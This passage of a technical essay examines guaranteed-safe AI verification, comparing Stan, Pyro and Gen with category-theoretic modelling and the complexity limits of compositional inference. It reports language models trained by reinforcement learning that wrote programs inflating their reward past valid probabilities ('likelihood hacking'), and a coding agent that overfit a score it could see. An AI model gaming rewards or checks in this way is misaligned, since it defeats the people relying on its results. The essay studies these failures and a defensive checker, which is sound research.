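People are even harder to model. Ammann excludes chatbots from her proposal, along with problems that depend on individual actions that don't average out. But some of the AI systems she wants to contain could exploit human psychology, and one commenter asked her for a sound over-approximation of that. Another suggested treating people as safe from any message shorter than some number of bits. This fits her proposal that the AI should submit an answer only with a proof that it is the only correct one, so that the AI can convey at most one bit, by answering or declining. But few plans or essays are uniquely correct, and nobody knows how many bits are safe. Without that number, the only sound model of a reader is that any message might lead to any action, so the bound on the probability of harm is 1.

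In his reply to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, and to the dangers of general AI when they discuss importance. He called the claim that useful sound over-approximations are feasible "risible", which seems too strong for the transformer but about right for the chatbot's reader. He also argued that runtime monitoring would be pointless if one believed in the guarantee. This is less convincing, because the guarantee depends on the model, which the monitor checks. Ammann responds on importance that many narrow applications, such as verified software and secure power and water systems, would together limit the damage a rogue AI or human could do.

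### A bet on a lock

Goldhaber and Omohundro's list of projects includes a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds called this "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and bet $10,000 against $1,000 that the project would not succeed. A co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, apparently Goldhaber, took the bet.

Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet at the end of 2026 unless somebody has formally verified that a lock design resists mechanical picking and made at least three consistent copies. The design must allow at least a thousand distinct keys and be available to the people who try to pick the lock. If such a lock exists, he wins if an expert picks it by the end of 2027 and loses if credible attempts have failed. If it is unclear whether anyone made the lock, or nobody makes a credible attempt, each side gives half its stake to charity. A member of the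 team behind the forum LessWrong will arbitrate.

The taker later put his chances below 10 per cent, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had, but he did not concede. At these odds he breaks even with a 1 in 11 chance of winning, or about 9 per cent. No such lock seems to have appeared by early October 2026, so Hatfield-Dodds will probably win. His win would be only modest evidence about feasibility, since he would also win if nobody tried. Still, Ammann's reply ought to work best for small, closed devices such as locks.

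### Inference, and parts without specifications

Two technical objections apply even if the model is accurate. The first is that computing probabilities from it may take too long. For an arbitrary network of uncertain quantities, no known algorithm computes an exact probability in time polynomial in the network's size, and complexity theorists have strong reasons to think that none exists. Ammann's reply helps here too, because a verifier needs only an upper bound. If the true probability of failure is 0.001 and the specification allows 0.01, a bound of 0.005 is good enough. But a fast method may not find a bound better than 0.3, which would be useless.

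The other objection is that learned components have no specification. Verifying a component requires a statement of correct behaviour that doesn't refer to the component itself. For a sorting routine, the statement is that the output contains the same items as the input, in order. Nobody can write such a statement for a neural network that detects pedestrians, because nobody can define which arrays of pixels contain a pedestrian. Engineers can sometimes prove weaker properties, for instance that a slight change in brightness doesn't change the network's output.

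Hatfield-Dodds adds that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. Ammann largely agrees and replies that the guarantees concern the world model, which might contain small neural networks but nothing near that size. Omohundro would have the AI submit a program or control policy with a proof that a simple gatekeeper checks. These replies address size, but they don't supply a specification for a small network inside the world model, such as one that forecasts electricity demand, where the only available standard is past data.

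### Whether the language is the bottleneck

None of these arguments is about category theory, and Ammann's list of critiques has no entry on it. Published criticism of the categorical approach in particular seems very rare. The closest critics are people near the programme with practical doubts, such as Baez. This scarcity is only weak evidence in favour of the approach, because the full language is not yet public and a sceptic of formal verification has little reason to care which formalism it uses.

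The general critiques do suggest that the categorical approach works on the wrong bottleneck. Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs, but thinks that many of the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modelling and specification. Progress since then fits his view. Tegmark (2025), in a talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, reported that success rates for automated verification had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. AI systems that had to write verified code succeeded 82 per cent of the time in the language Dafny and 27 per cent in Lean. These figures are about software and don't show that anyone is getting better at modelling a physical system.

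A better modelling language does not supply the data needed to check a model's probabilities, as the warehouse example shows. Suppose the owner wants to measure the chance of a stockout after a late delivery, which is 0.4 in the model, to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. She needs to observe about 370 late deliveries. Deliveries are late on 14 per cent of days, so this takes more than seven years, and a change of supplier in that time could alter the probability. Rare events take even longer to check. To show from experience alone, with the same confidence, that a daily accident has probability below 1 in 10,000, she would need about 30,000 days without one, or 82 years.

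Ammann expects AI assistants to speed up modelling by suggesting parts of a model, looking for counterexamples and searching the scientific literature. Human experts would keep the result auditable. This might well save years of expert labour, but it can't produce measurements that nobody has made. Gathering data on physical systems would presumably fall to the programme's application teams, and ARIA has redirected those teams towards cybersecurity.

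A compositional language can help modellers use data more efficiently. If lateness depends only on the supplier, records from every warehouse that uses the same supplier can inform one delivery kernel, and the owner may not have to wait seven years. That assumption also needs to be tested against data. Statisticians who use Stan or Pyro already pool data in this way.

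## The case for mainstream probabilistic programming languages

Pooling records across warehouses is routine in a probabilistic programming language, where the user writes a statistical model as a program and the system does the inference. *posteriordb* (Magnusson, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that such languages have attracted hundreds of thousands of users over three decades, across nearly all of applied statistics. Nobody seems to have argued at length that ARIA should adopt one of them instead of funding new theory, but the case is easy to make. Stan and Pyro already work on real data, and their main purpose is to estimate the probabilities in a model, which no proof can supply.

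### Stan: a log-density and its gradient

Stan turns the user's program into a single function, the log-density. Given any values for the unknowns, this function returns the logarithm of their prior density times the probability of the data, up to a constant. Suppose the warehouse's owner has recorded ten storms and five late deliveries, and starts with no opinion about θ, the probability that a delivery is late in a storm. The log-density is then 5 log θ + 5 log(1 − θ). Stan also computes the gradient, or slope, by applying the chain rule to each operation in the program. At θ = 0.3 the slope is 5/0.3 − 5/0.7, or about 9.5, so somewhat larger values of θ fit better. (Internally Stan works with the log-odds of θ, which can be any real number, and adjusts the density to match.)

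Stan then draws samples from the posterior by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the current sample as the position of a ball on a surface that is low where the log-density is high. At each iteration the algorithm gives the ball a random push, simulates its motion in small steps with the gradient as the force, and proposes its final position as the next sample. The small steps introduce errors in the ball's energy, and the algorithm corrects for these errors exactly by rejecting some proposals. In the long run the ball visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The ball explores slowly if it rolls too briefly and can return to where it started if it rolls too long. The No-U-Turn sampler (NUTS), Stan's default, therefore extends the path forwards and backwards until it begins to double back, and then picks a point along it.

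The sampler needs only the log-density and its gradient, so the same code can fit a model of an epidemic or of exam results. *BlackJAX* (2024) credits Stan with leading the spread of such "black-box" samplers. However, the log-density has no gradient with respect to a discrete unknown, such as whether a delivery is late, so Stan requires the user to sum over such unknowns by hand.

Suppose the owner knows from the supplier's records that deliveries are late with probability 0.5 in a storm and 0.1 otherwise, but her own log lists only the weather and the stockouts. She wants to learn the two stockout probabilities, one for late deliveries and one for punctual ones. In Stan the model looks like this:

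```
data {
  int<lower=0> N;
  array[N] int<lower=0, upper=1> storm;
  array[N] int<lower=0, upper=1> stockout;
}
parameters {
  real<lower=0, upper=1> q_late;
  real<lower=0, upper=1> q_ontime;
}
model {
  q_late ~ beta(1, 1);
  q_ontime ~ beta(1, 1);
  for (n in 1:N) {
    real p_late = storm[n] ? 0.5 : 0.1;
    target += log_sum_exp(
      log(p_late)   + bernoulli_lpmf(stockout[n] | q_late),
      log1m(p_late) + bernoulli_lpmf(stockout[n] | q_ontime));
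  }
}
```

The `target` line adds each day's contribution to the log-density. For a storm day with a stockout, it adds the logarithm of 0.5 × q_late + 0.5 × q_ontime. This is the composition of kernels that gave 0.21 earlier, except that the stock table is now unknown. The *Latent Discrete Parameters* chapter of Stan's user's guide recommends `log_sum_exp` for such sums because it is numerically stable. The owner can afterwards calculate how likely it is that a hidden delivery was late. With the true values of 0.4 for q_late and 0.02 for q_ontime, a delivery on a storm day that ended in a stockout was late with probability 0.2/0.21, or about 0.95.

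In the long run, she can learn two rates from her log, the frequency of stockouts on storm days and on other days, and these determine the two unknowns. If the lateness probabilities were also unknown, she would have four unknowns but only two rates, and she could not recover the unknowns in any language without strong prior information.

### Pyro: traces, guides and enumeration

Pyro models are ordinary Python functions. When Pyro runs one, it records every random choice in a trace, with its name, its value and its log-probability. This is the warehouse again:

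```python
def model(storm, stockout):
    q_late = pyro.sample("q_late", dist.Beta(1., 1.))
    q_ontime = pyro.sample("q_ontime", dist.Beta(1., 1.))
    with pyro.plate("days", len(storm)):
        late = pyro.sample("late", dist.Bernoulli(0.1 + 0.4 * storm),
                           infer={"enumerate": "parallel"})
        q = late * q_late + (1 - late) * q_ontime
        pyro.sample("stockout", dist.Bernoulli(q), obs=stockout)
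```

The program describes the hidden delivery directly. The `infer` setting tells Pyro to try both values of `late` and sum the results, so the user no longer writes the sum. NumPyro's *toy mixture model discrete enumeration* does the same for a chain of exactly this shape. (NumPyro is a sister language built on JAX, a library for fast numerical computing on graphics chips.)

Enumeration is feasible here only because the days are independent once the probabilities are fixed. A year's log has 2³⁶⁵ possible combinations of deliveries, but Pyro needs only two terms for each day. If the owner had recorded a single monthly outcome that depended on all thirty deliveries in some irregular way, the sum would have about a billion terms. According to Pyro's release notes, reproduced by PyUp, such sums take little compute when the dependencies have narrow treewidth, meaning that their graph is close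 to a tree.

Pyro can use NUTS, but its characteristic method is stochastic variational inference. The user writes a second program, the guide, which proposes values for the unknowns and has adjustable parameters. Pyro changes these parameters to raise the evidence lower bound, which is the model's log-probability minus the guide's, averaged over the guide's proposals. This bound never exceeds the log-probability of the data, and reaches it only when the guide equals the posterior.

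In the example of the manager who finds the shelves empty without knowing the weather, a stockout has probability 0.0732, so the ceiling on the score is log 0.0732 = −2.615. A guide that proposes "late" half the time scores −2.780. The score rises as the guide proposes "late" more often, and reaches the ceiling at 0.765, the posterior from the first section. The guide can match the posterior exactly here, but it usually can't in larger models. Magnusson and colleagues note that variational methods often take less compute than sampling but often leave a bias.

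Neural networks can appear inside the model, for example to turn weather readings into a probability of lateness, or inside the guide, to turn new data directly into an approximate posterior. In *Stan's autodiff is 4x faster than JAX on CPU*, the Stan developer Bob Carpenter reports that the statistician Elizaveta Semenova moved from Stan to NumPyro because Stan made neural networks hard to write and didn't scale on graphics chips. This matters for ARIA because Ammann's world models are supposed to contain neural components.

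### Gen and GenJAX: users program the inference

Stan chooses the inference algorithm for the user, while Gen, a language embedded in Julia, and GenJAX, its counterpart in JAX, provide parts from which users build their own. *Probabilistic Programming with Vectorized Programmable Inference* (Becker, Huot et al., 2026) describes the interface that makes this possible. Every model supports operations that run it and return a trace, compute the probability density of a given trace, run the model with some choices fixed, or revise part of an existing trace. An inference algorithm can call these operations without depending on the model's internals.

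Their main example fits a curve to points of which about 10 per cent are outliers. Importance sampling draws many curves at random and weights them by how well they fit. Even with 100,000 curves, close to the limit of the chip's memory, the result was vague. Their custom algorithm instead alternates between updating the outlier labels and updating the curve. It computes the probability that each point is an outlier, given the current curve, and uses that probability to label the point at random as an outlier or not. It then updates the curve by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, given the current labels. This recovered the curve much more accurately, because each update method suits the kind of unknown it handles.

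*Program Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* (2022), a thesis that compares several languages, calls flexibility Gen's greatest strength but warns that beginners find Gen hard to use. Stan is probably a better choice for someone who wants a posterior quickly.

### The checks, and why they are not certificates

Statisticians have developed several tests for whether a sampler has worked:

- R-hat compares several chains, which are separate runs of the sampler from different starting points. It is close to 1 when the variation between chains is no larger than the variation within them, and users commonly distrust values above 1.01.
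- Effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would be as informative as the correlated draws in the chains.
- A divergence is a warning that the simulated ball's energy has gone badly wrong, usually because the surface curves too sharply for the step size.
- Simulation-based calibration tests the whole procedure on invented data. The user draws values from the prior, simulates data from them, fits the model, and records where the true values rank among the posterior draws. Over many repetitions each rank should come up equally often.

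These tests catch real problems. In *AutoStan* (Dürr, 2026), an AI agent fit a model in which the noise distributions for ordinary points and outliers could exchange roles. Different chains settled on different assignments, and R-hat rose to 1.52. The problem disappeared when the agent fixed the width of the outlier distribution. The agent also discarded a model that had produced 282 divergences.

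A test can still pass when the answer is wrong. Suppose a posterior has a small separate region with 5 per cent of the probability, and each chain settles there with probability 0.05 and never crosses between regions. If four chains are run, all of them will miss the region 81 per cent of the time. They will then agree, R-hat will be near 1, and there may be no divergences. If every disaster in the model lies in that region, the estimated risk will be zero. Simulation-based calibration might not help either, because it averages over data sets drawn from the prior and the model's owner has only one data set.

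Hamiltonian Monte Carlo provably converges to the posterior in total variation distance in many settings, but the theorems usually give no useful bound on how far away it is after a given run. Magnusson and colleagues give the example of the "funnel", a distribution with a wide mouth and a very narrow neck, which arises naturally when a model pools data across groups. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo converges to the funnel in the limit but can't sample it properly in any feasible time. Rewriting the model in other variables fixes this, but someone has to notice the problem first.

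Even perfect draws give an estimate with a margin of error. If the owner simulates 400 independent days and counts stockouts, her estimate of 0.0732 has a standard error of 0.013, so she can't tell whether the model meets the specification of 0.08. She needs about 5,900 days before the gap between the estimate and the specification is two standard errors. This may be good enough for a warehouse, but for a one-in-a-million accident, simple counting would take many millions of simulated days.

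### How large, and how fast

The database that Magnusson and colleagues describe, also called posteriordb, lets developers test samplers on 120 models, from a classic study of coaching in eight schools to Covid-19 epidemic models and Bayesian neural networks. Its reference draws, of high quality, show whether a fast method is also accurate. It doesn't rank languages by speed, and published timings cover a mixture of tasks and machines:

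| Task | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bias of a coin, importance sampling | 1 unknown, 50 flips, 2,000 samples | GenJAX 0.106 ms, NumPyro 0.151 ms, hand-written JAX 0.105 ms |
| Previous state of a Game of Life board | 1,048,576 yes-or-no unknowns | GenJAX: 500 sweeps in 2.8 s, about 93% of cells reproduced |
| Log-density and gradient, one comparison | not stated | Stan on an ordinary processor 4 times as fast as JAX there, and a fifth as fast as JAX on a graphics chip |

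The first two rows come from Becker and colleagues, and the last from Carpenter, relaying a result Simon Maskell presented at a Stan conference. Carpenter guesses that the typical Stan user has a five-year-old Windows laptop with no graphics chip, so switching to JAX would slow most users down. He also mentions a 1,000-parameter model of exam results that Stan fits badly because the model contains many funnels. A normalising flow, a neural network that learns to reshape a simple distribution into the posterior, fitted it almost perfectly.

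The Game of Life result is the most striking, because nobody could search all 2^1,000,000 boards. The algorithm can update many cells at once because each cell interacts only with its neighbours. But it returns a plausible board with about 70,000 wrong cells, which is useful for reconstruction but not for a verifier that needs to show that no dangerous board is possible. I know of no comparable timing for a language built directly on DOTS, so the speed comparison that matters most for ARIA's bet can't yet be made.

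### Language models as modellers

Ammann expects AI agents to write most world models, which would give an advantage to languages they already know. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes probabilistic programming as a natural choice of language for AI systems that do science, because a hypothesis becomes code that the system can generate, modify, compare with rival hypotheses and use to choose experiments.

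Dürr tested a modest version of this in March 2026. He gave Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent running Sonnet 4.6, about 56 lines of instructions and a short description of each of five data sets. The agent wrote a Stan model, ran it, saw its score on unseen data (the average negative log-density, so lower is better) and the sampler's diagnostics, and kept or reverted each change. On 500 points with outliers, the agent improved the score from 2.16 with a straight line to 1.23. The true model scored 1.14, and TabPFN, a neural network that predicts from tables without an explicit model, scored 1.25. For German football results, the agent immediately wrote a standard model with an attack and a defence strength for each team.

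Because the agent saw the score after every change, it also fitted some noise. On one data set its model scored slightly better than the true model, and on another it added a bend to a straight-line relationship. Dürr admits both and suggests changing the test data from time to time. The bend is more worrying for a safety case, since it would pass every diagnostic and a human auditor might well find a reason for it.

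Other results are narrower. *LLM-BI* (Huang, 2025) used a language model to choose priors and a likelihood from a written description, but only for linear regression. *AI4BayesCode* (2026) turns descriptions into validated samplers but is slower than Stan in some settings.

Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, found a more serious problem. They used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write programs in PyMC, another mainstream language, that explain three coin flips. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the program gave to the flips. No probability exceeds 1, so a program that gives a true probability can't score above 0. In both training runs, some programs scored between 7 and 20, the cap on the reward. A score of 7 corresponds to a "probability" of about 1,100. Such programs were rare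 (64 of about 17,500 valid programs in one run and 42 of about 17,000 in the other), but programs that inflated the probability appeared within five training steps.

The programs exploited the freedom these languages give trusted users to add any terms to the log-density. The remedy is to require that a program's probabilities for all possible data sets add up to 1. Karwowski and colleagues define a restricted language in which every data point enters the model exactly once, through a proper distribution, and prove that every program in it meets this requirement. Their prototype checker, SafeStan, applies the same rules to Stan. Of 1,163 Stan models collected online, 721 (62 per cent) fit the rules with at most minor changes. A common reason models failed was that the user had summed out a discrete unknown by hand. The warehouse program above would presumably fail for this reason. Karwowski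 and colleagues project that a built-in operation for such sums, together with proper priors, would raise the share that fit to about 80 per cent.

The theorem rules out only one way of cheating. A program can be a proper probability model and still describe the world incorrectly, and its inference can still fail. The test during training was also limited, since it didn't use the full compiler check and five of the eight programs it penalised had only mentioned a forbidden feature in a comment.

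### The languages compared

| | Stan | Pyro and NumPyro | Gen and GenJAX | Markov categories and DOTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What users can express | Continuous unknowns; discrete ones after summing by hand | Continuous and discrete unknowns in Python code | As Pyro, with random branching as a basic operation | Any kernels that obey the axioms; in DOTS, also machines and Petri nets without probabilities |
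| How models compose | One program gives one density | Functions call functions | Models call models through a shared interface | By algebraic laws, with maps that compare systems |
| Inference | Automatic, mainly NUTS | Guides, NUTS, enumeration | The user combines building blocks | Rules for rewriting, but no general algorithm |
| Learned components | Awkward | Neural networks in models and guides | Possible, through JAX in GenJAX's case | An aim of ARIA's programme |
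| Formal guarantees | Convergence in the limit, under conditions; proper models in SafeStan's fragment | Convergence in the limit for sampling; none on a guide's accuracy | Proof that GenJAX's core method of running models in parallel is correct | Theorems for every setting that satisfies the axioms; facts about wholes from checks on parts |
| Documented use | Physical, biological and social sciences | The same; NumPyro is widespread in physics | Robotics, 3D perception, data cleaning | Mostly small examples |

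In the table, the mainstream languages do better on everything a working modeller does today. *GenSBI* (2026) describes how a scientist can now assemble a simulator, a neural density estimator and a sampler within JAX alone. But none of these languages joins a Petri net to a differential equation and derives what follows for the combined system, and none produces a certificate in the sense of guaranteed safe AI.

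They also have no built-in way to express uncertainty without probabilities. For the storm probability between 0.05 and 0.2, the owner would naturally put a uniform prior on the range in Stan or Pyro. This gives an average stockout probability of 0.077, which appears to meet the specification of 0.08 although the worst case exceeds it. She can find the worst case by running the model once at each end of the range. But twenty such ranges have about a million combinations of end points, and in more complicated models the worst case needn't lie at an end point.

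### Category theory behind the language

If categorical probability is the theoretical counterpart of languages like Stan, as the Oxford team holds, users can go on writing ordinary programs while the theory determines what the programs mean and which transformations are safe. SQL users similarly benefit from Codd's algebra without knowing it. In the warehouse example, one program contains a sum and the other a hidden variable, and the laws of composition explain why both define the same distribution over the owner's records.

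There is some evidence that this works. SafeStan came from an ARIA-funded team that included Sam Staton and Younesse Kaddar of the Oxford project, and the team's proof uses s-finite kernels, which generalise Markov kernels to programs whose weights don't sum to 1. Becker and colleagues interpret GenJAX's core language in quasi-Borel spaces, which generalise measurable spaces so that distributions over functions make sense, and prove that running a model on many inputs at once gives the right distribution. *Probabilistic Programming with Programmable Variational Inference* (2024) also interprets a program as a measure on traces and a function that computes the program's result. LazyPPL, a research language, comes more directly from this kind of theory.

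Category theory's share of the credit is debatable. S-finite kernels are ordinary measure theory, and one could explain SafeStan's rules to a Stan user without mentioning them or category theory. Category theory contributed more to quasi-Borel spaces. But for a programme that aims to have usable tools by the end of 2027, a checker that accepts most existing Stan models has an obvious advantage over a new language with no users.

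This middle position is limited, because better semantics for Stan would still leave out the differential equations, software and Knightian uncertainty that Ammann's substrate has to cover. But Karwowski and colleagues cite a 2023 proposal by Dalrymple and Owen Lynch among those that saw probabilistic programming languages as capable of unifying the various formalisms. If that is right, the mainstream languages could be extended towards ARIA's goal, and the practical question would be whether their models can also be checked piece by piece.

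## Whether composing models makes inference tractable

Checking a model piece by piece saves work only if combining the answers for the pieces takes less computation than analysing the whole. No method can guarantee this for every model unless standard assumptions in complexity theory are false. Many useful models are still easy to analyse, and it matters what makes them easy.

### What the hardness theorems assume

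Gregory Cooper proved in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Inference Using Bayesian Belief Networks* (1990) that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. A Bayesian network is a graph of uncertain quantities, each with a table of its probabilities given the quantities that feed into it. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for thousands of scheduling, routing and logic problems for which no one has yet found one.

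Cooper's proof converts a logical formula into a network. For "(a or b) and (not a or c)", the network sets a, b and c by fair coin tosses and feeds the results through boxes that compute "or", "not" and "and". The output is true for four of the eight equally likely outcomes, so it is true with probability 0.5. For any formula, this probability is above zero exactly when the formula has a solution, and no known method always settles this quickly when there are hundreds of variables. Yet every box in the network is small, and the network is a string diagram that obeys all of Fritz's laws. So building a model from small parts by lawful composition does not guarantee that inference is tractable.

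Dan Roth went further in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (1996), showing that exact inference is at least as hard as counting solutions, because the probability times the number of outcomes gives the number of solutions (0.5 × 8 = 4). Counting solutions is probably much harder than finding one. He also showed that estimating the probability even to within an enormous factor is NP-hard.

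A fixed margin of error is a weaker requirement. If nothing has been observed yet, one can run the network repeatedly and count how often the event occurs. About 26,500 runs give its probability to within 0.01 with 99 per cent confidence, however many nodes there are. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks Is NP-Hard*, proved that conditioning on evidence makes even this kind of approximation NP-hard. For any logical formula, one can build a network in which some event, given the evidence, has probability 1 if the formula has no solution and almost 0 if it has one. A method that always came within 0.4 of the right answer would therefore determine whether the formula has a solution. Simulation fails on such a network because almost none of the runs match the evidence.

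In safety verification, estimating the probability of a future accident is the easier case, provided the accident isn't too rare to show up in simulation. It becomes the harder case when the estimate has to take account of sensor data already collected.

These theorems concern arbitrary networks, so inference might still be easier on restricted kinds of graph. *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2010), by Johan Kwisthout, Hans Bodlaender and Linda van der Gaag, limits how much such restrictions can help. Treewidth is, roughly, the number of variables one has to keep track of at once when working through a graph in the best order. The paper shows that if treewidth can grow without limit, no algorithm can handle every choice of probability tables in time much better than exponential in the treewidth. This result assumes the exponential time hypothesis,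 a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. Inference can still be easy for particular tables on a graph that is hard in general.

In *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (2019), Ackerman, Freer and Roy prove a different kind of limit, which doesn't depend on a conjecture. They construct two random quantities that a program can generate to any precision, but no program can compute the distribution of one given the other, however long it runs. They do this by encoding the answers to an undecidable problem (whether given programs ever halt) in the fine detail of the observed quantity. They also prove that conditioning becomes computable if the observation contains suitably smooth noise. Real sensors are noisy, so this limit probably matters less for a power grid than treewidth does. But it means a modelling language can't offer a conditioning operation that works on everything the language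 can express.

### Chains and grids

Suppose each day's weather is stormy or calm and depends only on the day before. Over 50 days there are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible histories. Multiplying the first day's probabilities by a two-by-two table 49 times gives the chance of a storm on the last day, which takes 196 multiplications. Each step needs only the current day's two probabilities, so the treewidth is 1.

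Now suppose 900 fields form a 30 by 30 square, and the chance that a field floods depends on whether its northern and western neighbours flood. We can work through the fields row by row, but at each step the states of 30 earlier fields still affect later ones, so each new field requires a table with 2³¹ entries. The calculation takes about 900 × 2³¹, or 2 × 10¹², operations. A machine that does ten billion a second needs a little over three minutes. For a 60 by 60 square, the same machine needs about 26,000 years.

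The string diagram for the fields is as regular as the one for the weather, and one can redraw it in countless ways, but in none of them does the frontier disappear. A diagram exposes structure that an algorithm can use, such as the narrow waist of the chain. It doesn't create any. (The kind of kernel matters too. If each field had a water level that was a linear function of its neighbours' levels plus normally distributed noise, 900 fields would take under a second, because ordinary matrix algebra does the whole calculation.)

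### Measuring the width of a diagram

In *Monoidal Width* (2022), Elena Di Lavore and Paweł Sobociński define a measure of this kind on diagrams themselves. They take a diagram apart step by step and give each step a weight. Separating two parts joined in sequence has a weight equal to the number of wires cut, while separating two parts that stand side by side has weight zero. The width of a decomposition is the largest weight of any of its steps, and the width of the diagram is the smallest width among its decompositions. The ways a diagram can be decomposed depend on the category, and for two suitable categories of graphs the width is essentially treewidth in one and rank width in the other.

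Rank width measures the complexity of the connections across a cut rather than their number. In a clique, a graph in which every node is joined to every other, treewidth grows with the number of nodes, but rank width stays at 1 because all nodes on one side of a cut have the same connections to the other side.

A similar difference appears in probability. In the last section, computing a monthly outcome that depended irregularly on thirty deliveries required a sum of about a billion terms. If the outcome is a penalty that depends only on how many deliveries were late, its single box can be replaced with a running count, which takes thirty small steps and fewer than a thousand multiplications in total. This replacement is valid only because the penalty depends on nothing but the count. Low rank width alone does not help when the tables are irregular. A clique has low rank width, but inference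 on one with arbitrary tables still takes exponential time by any known method.

Physicists met the same problem when they simulated quantum systems. A table with several indices is a tensor, and a string diagram of finite kernels is a tensor network. A program evaluates the network by repeatedly merging two tables, summing over the wires they share. The order of the merges determines how much computation this takes, as it did for the two orders of multiplication in the warehouse. Finding the best order is NP-hard, though heuristics often find good ones. For general tables, treewidth still limits how much even the best order can reduce the computation.

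Dice, a probabilistic programming language for discrete models, uses structure that treewidth does not capture. Steven Holtzen, Guy Van den Broeck and Todd Millstein describe it in *Scaling Exact Inference for Discrete Probabilistic Programs* (2020). The compiler separates a program's logic from its numbers. For the warehouse, the logic is "stockout if late and A, or if not late and B", where A has probability 0.4 and B has 0.02. The compiler turns this logic into a binary decision diagram, a graph that tests one variable at a time and merges branches that lead to the same outcomes. One pass through the graph with the numbers then gives 0.0732, the same answer as the matrices. Dice also compiles each function once and reuses the result wherever the program calls it, so composition directly saves work. Holtzen and colleagues report exact answers for programs with hundreds of thousands of random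 variables. They also prove that inference in Dice is PSPACE-hard, which is probably worse than NP-hard, so its successes depend on how regular the programs are.

Another option, suggested by Jacobs and colleagues, is to compute backward kernels in advance for common situations, such as a standard set of medical findings, so that nobody has to wait for an update. Their example had six rows, but thirty yes-or-no findings would need about a billion rows, so this suits only small sets of evidence.

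### A test on Markov decision processes

Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs*, ran the most direct test of whether string diagrams speed up verification. In a Markov decision process (MDP), a policy chooses an action in each state and chance then determines the next state. They compute the highest expected reward, such as money earned or time used, that any policy can achieve.

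They cut a large MDP into open MDPs, which have entrances and exits. They can join these in sequence, put them side by side, or feed an exit back to an entrance to make a loop. They want a summary of each component that is small but sufficient, together with the others, to work out the summary of the whole.

Expected rewards alone are not enough to compose solutions. Suppose a robot completes one task with probability 0.9, earning 10, and then another with probability 0.8, earning 5. The expected rewards are 9 and 4, but the expected reward for completing both is 0.72 × 15 = 10.8, which can't be calculated from 9 and 4 alone. With the success probabilities as well, it can be calculated as 0.9 × 4 + 9 × 0.8 = 10.8. Watanabe and colleagues prove this rule in general, along with a rule for loops that reduces to a small set of linear equations. When each solution records both the success probability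 and the expected reward, the solution of a composed diagram equals the composition of the solutions.

A component's summary has to cover every policy that might turn out best, so their program, CompMDP, lists the policies' results and discards any that another policy beats on every count. Users can also "freeze" part of a diagram, which hands that part whole to PRISM, an established model checker (a program that checks specifications by exhaustive calculation). On a laptop with 16 GB of memory, and with a limit of 20 minutes, the times were:

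| Model | States | Composed down to single states | Partly frozen | PRISM alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packets (batches of network packets) | 250,000 | Over 20 min | 1–3 s | 56–65 s |
| Patrol (tasks, rooms, floors, buildings) | 10⁸ | 22 s | 22 s | Over 20 min |
| Wholesale (items, dispatches, pipelines) | 5 × 10⁷ | Over 20 min | 14 s | Over 20 min |

Other versions of Patrol had a billion states and took 22 to 30 seconds. These are large gains, but full composition failed on the other two kinds of model, Packets and Wholesale. The lower layer of Packets has no clear compositional structure, and Wholesale has more actions in each state and so more policies to store. Nobody knows in advance how many levels to freeze, though Watanabe and colleagues suggest about half.

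CompMDP was fast because both large models contain many copies of the same component, which it solves only once. When the team disguised some copies as different components, so that CompMDP had two, three or four times as many to solve, the running time rose in proportion. The team also designed all the models itself, drawing on real problems. A large system with few repeated parts would presumably gain much less.

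The type of composition matters even more for ARIA. Watanabe and colleagues join tasks that happen one after another, so the numbers of states add up, and ten rooms with 1,000 states each make 10,000. When machines run at the same time, the numbers multiply instead, as they did for the ten lorries in section 2. The parts of grids and supply chains mostly run at the same time. Watanabe and colleagues leave this parallel case out of scope and think it would need a much richer summary of each component. An older method for parallel systems uses assumptions and guarantees, as DOTS does, but cannot always find them automatically.

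### Better summaries, and loops that amplify errors

CompMDP goes through policies one at a time, and their number grows exponentially with the number of states in a component. In *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs*, Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues (2024) instead compute upper and lower bounds on what the full set of policies can achieve. They report tight bounds for models with billions of states.

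They address the problem that the best policy for a component depends on the rest of the system. Suppose one policy leaves a component by its two exits with probabilities 0.2 and 0.7, and another with 0.6 and 0.2. If the rest of the system reaches the goal with probability 0.8 from the first exit and 0.3 from the second, the policies reach the goal with probabilities 0.37 and 0.54, so the second is better. If the rest of the system instead reaches the goal with probabilities 0.2 and 0.7 from those exits, the results are 0.53 and 0.26, and the first is better. The bounds therefore have to cover the whole range of trade-offs, known as the Pareto curve.

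*Compositional Value Iteration with Pareto Caching* (Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2024) calculates only the trade-offs that the surrounding diagram needs, and reuses earlier answers for similar questions, with a bound on the error. If the stored upper and lower bounds are too far apart for a new question, the algorithm analyses the component again. Its answers are sound whenever it stops, but no one has yet proved that it always stops. *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs* (2025) extends the approach to specifications that require something to keep happening forever, such as a robot returning to its charger.

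Loops can greatly amplify uncertainty about a component. Suppose that on each visit to a component the system reaches the goal with a probability known only to lie between 0.001 and 0.009, returns to the start with probability 0.99, and otherwise fails. The overall chance of reaching the goal then lies anywhere from 0.001/0.01 = 0.1 to 0.009/0.01 = 0.9, so an uncertainty of 0.008 in the component makes a sound bound on the whole almost useless. Conversely, an error in a component that the best policy never visits has no effect on the result. A feedback controller is a loop by design, so a verifier can't assume that good bounds on the parts will give a good bound on the system.

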